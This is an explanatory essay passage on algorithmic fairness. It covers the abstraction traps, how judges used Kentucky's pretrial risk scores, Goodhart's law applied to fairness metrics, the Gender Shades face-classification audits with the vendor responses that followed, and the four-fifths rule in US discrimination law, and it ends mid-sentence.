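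*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness researchers usually include too little context because they learned to rely on abstraction as programmers. Abstraction means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest, which lets a programmer reuse it without knowing who will run it or why. According to the paper, this fails for fairness because fairness is a property of social settings such as courts and workplaces, so calling software fair on its own is a category error. The paper describes five traps that researchers fall into by leaving out the social setting.

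### One risk score and five traps

Suppose a county wants to jail fewer people before trial. It commissions a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, and judges see the score before deciding whether to release the defendant. The developers guarantee equal false positive rates for Black and White defendants. In each group, of the defendants who would come to court, the score flags 20% as high risk.

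The framing trap is failing to model the whole system that people want to be fair. In this county, judges make the final decision. Suppose they detain everyone the score flags, plus 25% of the unflagged Black defendants and 10% of the unflagged White defendants.

| Defendants who would have come to court | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and detained | 200 | 200 |
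| Not flagged, but detained anyway | 200 | 80 |
| Share detained | 40% | 28% |

The score meets its guarantee exactly, but the court still has a gap of 12 percentage points. This can also happen when several programs feed into one decision. *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching page about the traps, warns that components that seem fair individually can add up to an unfair system.

A neighboring county then buys the score and falls into the portability trap, which is reusing a system in a setting it does not suit. The courthouse there might be an hour from the nearest bus stop, so most people who miss hearings don't have cars. Retraining the score on local records would adjust its predictions but would not settle whether it is fair to jail people for not having a car. Selbst and colleagues compare this to a French development project that sent light bulbs and generators to West Africa.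 The equipment failed, and its designers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people would pay for electricity.

The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of a concept like fairness. Part of that meaning is procedural. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason can be legal, although the outcome is identical. Fairness also depends on context, and people can legitimately argue about it and change their minds. The county's guarantee doesn't address whether a defendant can challenge a mistake in their record. Selbst and colleagues suggest a formal process in which defense attorneys can contest a score before the judge.

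The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who work out the purpose of such questions have a reason to lie, and a developer who assumed honest answers will get the scores wrong. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resent it. A score can also change a court's goals. Criminal law recognizes at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score that measures only dangerousness may lead judges to give the other reasons less weight. After an election, a new government could use the same score to jail more people.

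Finally, the solutionism trap is forgetting that the best solution may not involve technology. The county could release everyone charged with a nonviolent offense, or pay for bus fares. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses, with no bail. The program reduced the total time they spent in jail by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. People can disagree about whether that was worth it, but the county should compare any new score with policies like this one.

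Selbst and colleagues recommend checking for the traps in the opposite order, starting with solutionism, since there is no point in framing a tool correctly if nobody should build it. They argue mostly from theory and examples, so their paper doesn't show how much leaving out the judge matters in practice.

### What judges did with the scores

According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976. A 2011 law made them mandatory, and judges began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with lower scores.

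Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, complained that there was virtually no evidence about how such scores affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. Researchers had mostly calculated what should happen if judges used them. She compared Kentucky judges' decisions before and after the change. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. Judges then returned to their earlier habits, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

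Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the results with what the tool recommended. If judges had followed it, releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. They rose by 4, from 63% to 67%, or about a ninth of what the recommendations implied. (This is not directly comparable with the 13 points, which count releases without bail. A defendant who could afford bail might have gone home under either policy.)

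Judges also departed from the recommendations unevenly. The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to overrule the tool for Black defendants than for White defendants (The Intercept also covers this result). This resembles the invented county, where equal scores led to unequal detention.

In later work, Albright tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Judges had seen scores before 2011, so they learned little new about a defendant from a recommendation based on the same score. If they only cared about predicting misconduct, the recommendation should have made no difference. But judges may also be blamed when someone they release commits a crime, and they can deflect some of the blame by pointing to a recommendation. Judges did become more lenient in the lower-risk cases, where the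 recommendation applied, as we would expect if they were concerned about blame.

A test of the score alone would have missed all of this, because the score's accuracy and error rates could have been identical in 2010 and 2012 while the judges' decisions changed. A single early test of the whole system would also have been misleading, since it would have shown the rise in releases but not the later decline. Stevenson's comparison covers only one state, where other things may have changed at the same time. Albright's comparison is stronger on this point because it also uses cases on the other side of the score cutoff, where the lenient recommendation did not apply.

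Evidence from other places suggests that judges vary a lot. An opinion piece in The Hill reports that pretrial detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after it adopted a risk tool, but fell dramatically in New Jersey, partly because of the state's tool. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of Virginia's sentencing tool was highly variable, though the tool had a reputation as a national model. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, who invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Interviews can't show how often judges do this, but they do show that judges can use a score to excuse harshness as well as leniency.

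### When a measure becomes a target

Since the judges matter so much, a county might set a fairness target for the whole court. This would measure more of the system, but it would also give officials a reason to change the number in whatever way is easiest. Goodhart's law, in the wording that Marilyn Strathern popularized in 1997, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One example is the people in Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty.

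The hiring tool from the first section shows how easily a company can improve a fairness metric without helping the disadvantaged group. The tool selected 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men for interviews, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6. The company could raise the ratio to 0.8 by interviewing 20 more women. It could also reach 0.8 without interviewing any more women, by rejecting 25 of the men it had selected. The selection rates would then be 30% for women and 37.5% for men.

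Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to this problem. Developers often build fairness in as a constraint, so the program looks for the most accurate predictions that also keep, say, the error rates of two groups equal. This assumes that the fairness measure keeps its meaning once a program enforces it. Weerts and colleagues think it often won't, because equal numbers correspond to a fair distribution of benefits and burdens only under particular assumptions about why the groups differed in the first place.

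Suppose one group of employees gets lower appraisal scores than another. If biased managers take about the same amount off everyone in the group, then lowering the group's cutoff by that amount corrects the error. Now suppose a test finds fewer cases of a disease in one group because more of its members have no symptoms. Doctors could treat more people from that group until the treatment rates are equal, but they would not know whom to treat, and the treatment has severe side effects. The program closes the gap in the same way in both cases, whatever the cause.

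Weerts and colleagues are most worried about levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose a medical test catches 90% of sick people in group A and 70% in group B, with false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both. Adjusting the cutoff can't make the test more informative for group B. A program can still equalize the error rates by ignoring the test for a random quarter of group A and treating a random tenth of those people. It then catches 70% of the sick people in group A (three-quarters of 90%, plus a quarter of 10%) and still has a false alarm rate of 10%. Out of every 100 sick people in group A, 20 fewer are treated, and nobody in group B benefits.

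Hiring can differ from medicine in this respect. If the company has a fixed number of interviews, an interview that a man loses can go to a woman.

These examples are good reasons not to enforce a formula automatically. They don't show that fairness measures are more exposed to Goodhart's law than other targets, such as school test scores, because Weerts and colleagues don't compare the two. They also say their examples are highly stylized and cover only direct, short-term effects.

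### Four uses for formal work

Some computer scientists accept most of these criticisms and still think formal work can help people who want large social changes. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) describe four ways it can help and say each has its own dangers.

Computing can serve as a diagnostic by measuring problems that people would otherwise struggle to document. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records, a pattern nobody could have established from their own searches. Abebe and colleagues used search data from across Africa to find where people looking for health information were getting poor results, such as natural cures for HIV. A diagnosis does not come with a technical fix, so officials are less likely to adopt it as a substitute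 for reform. But it may also lead to no action at all. Homelessness is already well known, and better figures have not produced the will to end it.

As a formalizer, computing forces people to say what they want. Suppose a city has one subsidy and two struggling families. The subsidy would reduce family A's chance of financial ruin from 60% to 50%, and family B's from 40% to 10%. The city should help B if it wants as few ruined families as possible, but A if it wants to protect the family in the most danger. Officials who promise to "help struggling families" may never notice that they have to choose between these goals. Abebe and colleagues report that in some cases the two goals rank families in exactly opposite orders.

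The same exercise can expose a bad choice of outcome. The legal question at a bail hearing is whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone. Many scores instead predict whether the defendant will miss a court date for any reason, including getting the date wrong, so they make defendants look more dangerous than they are. Once developers have written down the outcome they are predicting, a defense lawyer can object to it.

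Computing can also provide a rebuttal by showing that a technical plan can't work. US immigration officials wanted software to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing experts wrote that no computational method could assess this reliably, and the agency later dropped the plan. The proofs that certain fairness definitions can't all hold together are rebuttals too, and they apply to every possible risk score. The danger is that officials will respond to a rebuttal by asking for a version that works. Nabil Hassein made this point about face recognition, arguing that making it equally accurate for Black people is a very different goal from stopping the police from using it on them.

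The fourth role is synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes software that decides who gets welfare, housing or a visit from child protection workers, but her main subject is poverty. Abebe and colleagues think the book got more attention because it was about algorithms. The risk is that people blame the software and overlook the larger problem. When a company in Finland paid a prison for inmates to label data for an AI system, well-known critics of technology condemned the prison's practices, although cheap prison labor is much older than AI.

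### Are algorithms easier to question than people?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) goes further and argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Suppose a human recruiter, rather than the hiring tool, had denied interviews to the women who complained. Their lawyer could ask him why, but he might lie or not know the reason. According to one eye-tracking study, hiring managers spend an average of six seconds on a résumé.

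A lawyer can investigate a hiring tool in ways that would be impossible with a person. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, which builds the screener from past data. A lawyer with access to the screener can change one fact about an applicant and score the applicant again. If the lawyer also has the trainer, they can see which outcome the developers told it to predict, which information they supplied and whose records they used. A police department that trains a tool to predict arrests will hire different officers from one that trains it to predict good relations with the community. The lawyer can see that choice in the tool's design, whereas a chief who hires "good officers" may never state what "good" means.

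They also show that a gap in a screener's results can be split into parts. Some of the gap may come from the choice of outcome, some from the choice of inputs and some from how the developers trained the screener. The rest reflects existing differences between the groups, such as one group having worse schools. An auditor can check for sabotage by retraining the screener on the same data and seeing whether the new version is much more accurate.

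The hospital program that used cost in place of illness supports this argument. Outside researchers could identify the mistake because the developers had specified the label, and they could test other labels by retraining the model. If doctors had chosen patients by instinct and favored expensive ones, the mistake would have been much harder to prove.

However, the argument depends on records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store their training data and make it available for inspection, and they warn that detecting discrimination could become even harder without such safeguards. Their framework also does not yet suit systems that retrain constantly, such as online advertising, because the company may not have saved the version that made a particular decision.

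### Where the two sides disagree

The abstraction traps and the case for formal models conflict less than one might expect. Selbst and colleagues write that avoiding the formalism trap does not necessarily mean rejecting mathematics, and Abebe and colleagues draw on the traps in their own paper. The Kentucky findings support both sides. A fairness guarantee for a score can be nearly worthless if it does not account for the judge, but researchers could compare how judges treated similar Black and White defendants only because the state had scored those defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues had pointed out that, with proper regulation, a system that combines people and algorithms would make it possible to see each time a person overruled the algorithm.

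Researchers disagree about what to compare an algorithm with. Kleinberg and colleagues mostly compare it with the person who would otherwise decide, and cite an estimate that New York could in principle jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. That would require judges to detain the people the algorithm ranks as riskiest, and Kentucky's experience makes it hard to treat such a figure as a forecast. Selbst and colleagues would also compare the algorithm with policies that need no prediction at all.

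They also disagree about where responsibility ends. If a gap in hiring reflects worse schools, Kleinberg and colleagues place its cause outside the decision process. This makes sense in a lawsuit, where a court must decide whether the employer broke the law, but less so for a government that wants to reduce inequality, because schools may be what it can improve most.

The hardest question is whether formal work takes attention away from larger reforms. Los Angeles used a computer system to ration scarce housing among homeless people. The system contributed to a city strategy in 2016, and policy changes that increased funding for low-income housing followed. But Eubanks criticizes the system for treating a basic need as something to allocate strategically, and argues that systems like it turned questions about what people owe each other into questions about efficiency.

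Settling this would take more than a few striking cases. Researchers could follow counties that adopted a risk score and similar counties that did not, and count the other bail reforms each group passed over the next ten years. If the adopters passed fewer, that would suggest the scores had displaced other reforms. If lawmakers in those counties often cited data from the scores when they restricted bail or funded transport to court, that would suggest the scores had supplied evidence for reform. Until then, it seems reasonable to worry more about "fair" versions of a tool than about measurements of existing systems, because only the tool gives officials something to adopt in place of a reform.

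### How to set the boundary

Here is a procedure that draws on both sides, applied to the company with the hiring tool.

1. Write down the decision that affects people, and measure that. In this case it is who gets an interview, which may differ from whom the tool selects.
2. Describe the option of not building the system. The company could keep its present process, or interview everyone who meets the advertised requirements. Measure these in the same way as the tool, and decide in advance what result would make you abandon it.
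3. List everyone who can change the decision or the data: recruiters, the managers who write appraisals, applicants and the vendor. Include anyone who could plausibly reverse your conclusion. The judges in the invented county turned a gap of zero into one of 12 points, so they belong inside the boundary.
4. Trace the feedback. Ask how each person on the list will behave once they know about the tool, and what data their behavior will produce. The company only learns how well people work if it hires them, so the tool's mistaken rejections will never appear in its records. Plan to measure again after several years, since Kentucky's early gains faded.
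5. Publish what you left out next to the result. If the recruiters are outside the boundary, the company can claim that its software has equal error rates, but not that its hiring is fair.

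## Publishing error rates of named products: Gender Shades and its effects

A vendor that learns its hiring tool is worse at judging women can fix the tool, or do nothing and hope its customers never find out. Doing nothing becomes riskier once somebody publishes the result and names the vendor. Gender Shades, the best-known attempt to use publicity this way, tested software that labels photographed faces as male or female.

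*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its service as Face++. Buolamwini told Congress that she came to the subject after face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019).

### 1,270 members of parliament

Existing collections of test photographs contained few women with darker skin. In one that NIST, the US government's standards institute, released in 2015, they made up only 4.4% of the people, while men with lighter skin made up 59.4%.

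Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries whose parliaments had a high share of women and whose populations were near either end of the range of skin color. Politicians were convenient because their names are known and their portraits are free to use.

Gender Shades labeled skin type instead of race because people whom Americans call Black have many different skin colors and racial categories vary between countries. It used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Three people, including both authors, labeled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so a labeling mistake of one step changes a portrait's group only between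 types III and IV. The scale is crude for this purpose because three of its six types can describe people seen as White.

Gender Shades labeled people's gender based on names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance. It used two categories because the products did, so it does not measure how the products treat people who are neither male nor female.

### What the overall accuracy concealed

The table gives the share of each group whose gender the product got wrong in the spring of 2017.

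| | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value. Its figures only add up if the error rate is the share of each group that the product misclassified, which is also how the follow-up study defines it.)

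IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women, 38 of the 318 darker-skinned men, 21 of the 296 lighter-skinned women and 1 of the 385 lighter-skinned men. That is 154 errors in 1,270 portraits, or 12.1%, so IBM could have advertised the product as 88% accurate. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people but accounted for 61% of the errors.

The problem would have been even harder to see on the older government collection. If IBM's product had kept its error rate for each group, its overall error rate there would have been only 5.1%, because the collection has few darker-skinned women and many lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone also understates the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

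Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately to check whether photo quality explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. South Africa's portraits were similar in quality to the European ones, and its parliament had 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. The error rates for darker-skinned South African women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's product made no errors on the other South African members. Poor photographs therefore can't explain most of the gap, but skin color may not be the whole explanation. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that some facial shapes, or some of the ways women in different places show their gender, may also have been rare in the companies' training data.

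### Private warning, publication and re-test

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. The Gender Shades researchers did much the same. On December 19, 2017, they sent the paper to all three companies with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results on February 9, 2018, and the version with names became public. Two weeks later, Buolamwini presented the paper at the first FAT* conference, together with IBM's results for its updated product.

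*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products on August 21, 2018, using the same portraits. It also added Amazon, which sold its Rekognition service to police, and a small company called Kairos.

| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
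| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions. IBM took 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men but did about as badly on darker-skinned women as those three companies had a year earlier.

### Did publication cause the improvement?

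Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group for the companies named in Gender Shades. Nobody tested them in 2017, so they might have started with higher error rates and improved just as quickly. Kairos was also exposed to the audit's influence, since Raji and Buolamwini chose it because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The companies to be named were not chosen at random, and a comparison of three companies with two would be weak even if they had been. Companies in this business also release new versions regularly, with or without bad publicity.

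The companies' own statements are better evidence that the audit contributed to the updates. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced them. Valley News quotes Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, as saying of an email from Buolamwini, "I responded pretty much right away." Companies have some reason to exaggerate how seriously they take criticism, but two companies would be unlikely to credit an audit that had played no part.

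The error rate fell by more percentage points for darker-skinned women than for any other group, but this group also had the most errors to remove, so the larger drop may not show that the companies were responding to the audit. IBM's errors on darker-skinned women fell by about half, from 94 to 46, while its errors on everybody else fell by about five-sixths, from about 60 to 10. That looks more like a general improvement than a fix aimed at darker-skinned women.

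The companies might also have tuned their products to these particular portraits. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the collection with any company, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild it. A later test makes this explanation less likely. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three products in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. On the gender task, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no published audit had covered.

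Amazon's gap had therefore almost disappeared within about nine months of the publication that named it. This looks like the same effect again, but Amazon says it had already made major improvements in November 2018, two months before Raji and Buolamwini published. The audits very probably led the companies to give this problem higher priority, but we can't tell from the data how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

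### Fixing only what the auditors measured

Raji and colleagues also tested the products on other tasks, including estimating a person's age, where they counted an answer as correct if it was within an eight-year margin. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups on this task was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and the products were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may only fix disparities in tasks that somebody has publicly audited.

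The pattern fits this suggestion but does not establish it. Nobody had measured the age gap before the audits, so it may have narrowed too. Age is also harder to estimate (Amazon got only 58% of ages right overall), which leaves more room for gaps. The celebrities were not matched for age either. The lighter-skinned women were 32 on average and the darker-skinned women 37, so part of the gap between them may reflect how well the products handle different ages. Clarifai, which had never been audited, had a smaller age gap than either of the others, at 11.2 points.

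A better reason for concern is that the audited task may not have been worth improving. Few people are harmed when a program wrongly guesses their gender from a photograph, at least compared with people whom the police wrongly arrest. Raji and colleagues argue that gender classification can harm transgender people even when it works as designed. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the task partly because, as MIT News explained at the time, a choice between two labels made the products' performance particularly easy to assess statistically.

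### Amazon's objection

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, replied in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Its main objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition. Facial analysis describes a face, for example by classifying its gender or detecting a smile. Facial recognition compares faces to find out whether two photographs show the same person, which is what police use it for. Amazon said these were separate features with different technology and training data, so errors in one could not measure the accuracy of the other.

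Amazon also objected to how the researchers had counted errors. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon told police to ignore any match below 99%. The researchers had not reported using a threshold. Amazon also said the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. It also searched for parliamentary portraits among a million other faces and found no false matches at 99% confidence.

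About two dozen researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, answered in an open letter in April 2019. According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, they denied that facial analysis and facial recognition were completely different. Developers can train facial analysis models on facial recognition data, for example, so bias in one is "cause for concern in the other".

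Amazon was right that gender classification is only a proxy for the facial recognition that police use. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the audit had weak content validity as a measure of facial recognition. But this only makes the result inconclusive about recognition, and does not show that recognition was fair.

The argument about confidence is weaker. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), the default confidence threshold was 80%, which an Amazon spokesperson called acceptable for photographs of hot dogs and chairs. The spokesperson said police should use 95% or higher, and an Amazon manager then raised the figure to 99% in a blog post. Police officers who never changed the default would have been using a lower threshold than Amazon said they should.

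A high threshold can also hide errors without helping the people affected. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the Gender Shades test, counting only answers with at least 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. In the 2017 audit, IBM's product was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a threshold is likely to discard more answers about them than about other groups. An honest report would give the share of each group that gets no answer alongside the error rate. Amazon similarly reported that its search test produced no false matches, but not how many true matches the 99% threshold would miss.

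### Official tests of facial recognition

NIST answered much of the question about face recognition in December 2019, when it published tests of 189 algorithms from most of the industry. In one-to-one matching, a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks by face. A false positive is a match between two different people. For many algorithms, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, and NIST often found the highest rates for African American women. The gap varied widely between algorithms.

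The guess in the open letter was therefore right about the industry, and the group with the highest error rates in gender classification often had high error rates in NIST's tests too. The NIST results don't settle the dispute about Rekognition itself, which Amazon said nobody could download and test outside Amazon's own systems.

Large gaps still appear in software that police use. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face search police use on their national database, and the government published the results in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. As with IBM's classifier, the average for Black people did not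 show that the risk was mostly to women. The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm without a significant bias.

Even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when police scan a crowd. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted. If the software flags all 10 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, or about 100 people, then 91% of the people it flags are innocent. Buolamwini reported the same percentage for South Wales Police between May 2017 and March 2018, when the force stored the faces of more than 2,400 people its system had misidentified.

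### The sales pauses of 2020

Campaigners soon used the audits to argue against selling the technology at all. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

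The audits were only partly responsible for this. They had been public for more than a year, and Amazon had spent much of that time disputing them. The companies acted only under pressure from the protests, but by then the audits had given people a specific complaint about a specific product.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the features that estimate a person's gender and age, including the gender classifier it had improved after Gender Shades. IBM's exit was less complete than it sounded, since in 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching. Police could also still buy from companies that had not paused sales.

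### Accurate surveillance

Nabil Hassein's objection to making face recognition work equally well for Black people applies to publishing error rates. If a product's errors are the main argument against it, correcting them removes the argument and leaves police with a more effective way to follow people. Buolamwini largely agrees. She told Congress that face-based tools "can be abused" regardless of their accuracy, and asked for a moratorium on police use until there were proper rules.

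Collecting data to correct unequal error rates can be intrusive. IBM built a more varied collection of a million faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them. Raji and colleagues also describe a company that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to improve its product using millions of citizens' faces.

The re-test measured errors, not sales, so it can't show whether better accuracy led to more surveillance. But lawmakers were already considering audits as a form of approval, and several bills in 2019 would have allowed the technology only if it did well on tests like Gender Shades. Written testimony on the House Oversight Committee website warned that narrow standards could become "checkbox certification", which lets vendors call a product safe regardless of how customers use it.

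Raji and colleagues sensibly propose that a bad audit result can justify stopping a product, but a good one should not be enough to justify using it. The same asymmetry makes bias benchmarks for language models more useful when a model scores badly. The rule also gives companies less reason to train their products for the test, because they gain less by passing it.

### Why this audit got results

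Many of the studies in earlier sections found faults at least as serious, but few led to such quick changes. One difference was that Gender Shades tested the products through a public service open to any developer, which did not require the companies' permission. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's confidential records to find the fault in the cost score.

The result was also easy to understand. Everyone agreed that calling a woman a man was an error, so there was no dispute like the one over COMPAS about which rate to use. The New York Times summed up the finding in the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Gender Shades named three competitors at once, so each had to worry about being the last to improve.

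Perhaps most importantly, the fix was cheap and didn't hurt anyone's profits. IBM and Microsoft indicated that more varied training data was a large part of it, and the overall error rate fell along with the gap between groups, so customers got a better product. By contrast, a court that wants equal false positive rates from a risk score may have to miss more reoffenders, and publicity can't remove that tradeoff.

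These conditions may not last once companies have seen the effects of an audit. In September 2019 IBM removed the facial recognition features from its public service, and after the re-test Kairos put its own features behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues point out that these restrictions protect developers from a flawed product but make it harder to audit, even though large business customers may still be using it.

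## A numerical threshold in law: the four-fifths rule from 1978 to 2026

Publishing error rates influences companies that worry about their reputation, but a law can also bind those that don't. The best-known number in US discrimination law is four-fifths, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough guide to which employers to examine more closely. Programmers later copied it into fairness software as if it were the law. In 2026 the government began to withdraw the document that contains it.

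### Disparate impact, 1971 to 1991

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black workers more often than White ones, and neither had much to do with performing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. An employer could defend a requirement by showing that it was related to job performance.

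The Court made these cases harder to win in 1989. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, workers at an Alaska salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and the other jobs mostly to White people. The Court ruled that this imbalance alone did not prove their case, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also required them to prove that the practice was unjustified. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved the burden of justifying the practice to the employer but still required workers to identify it.

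The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three stages that a case has gone through since then:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

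In the hiring example, the women could first show that the tool selects 30% of them and 50% of the men. The company would then have to show that the tool picks people who do the job well. If it could, the women would need to find another method, perhaps a different tool or a work sample, that identifies equally good employees and rejects fewer women. The company might win with a ratio of 0.6, and another company might lose with 0.85.

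### Where the four-fifths rule fits

None of the three stages includes a number. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. It uses the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is supposed to validate it, usually with a study that connects the procedure to job performance.

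The rule therefore helps agencies with limited staff decide where to look, and applies only to the first stage. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, note that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a worker to win in court. Judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a gap. Judges also have to decide which people to compare. Someone who thinks the fire service in Brooklyn hires too few women could compare its firefighters with the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some workers have lost cases because they chose too broad a population.

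Four invented cases show why courts don't rely on the ratio alone.

| Selected from the first group | Selected from the second group | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | No |
| 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | No |

The rule works well in the first case. The second group's rate is half the first group's, and an employer who drew 90 names at random would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

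In the second case, selecting just one more applicant from the second group would have made the ratio 1. An employer with seven jobs to fill and two groups of five applicants can't pass, because the most even split possible is four and three.

In the third case the employer passes, although chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion tries. The second group has 500 fewer jobs than it would have had at the first group's rate. Significance tests can mislead in the opposite direction. If an employer selected 50% of one group and 49% of another, with 100,000 people in each, chance could not plausibly explain the difference, but many people would consider it too small to matter.

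The fourth case might be a background check that rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. If the agencies had defined the ratio by rejection rates, it would be 0.2. Because they defined it by selection rates, a procedure that accepts at least 80% of every group always passes the rule, however much its rejection rates differ.

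The Guidelines include exceptions that address some of these problems. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Under these exceptions, an agency could ignore the second case and pursue the third.

### How the ratio became a software metric

In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula that a program could apply to any dataset:

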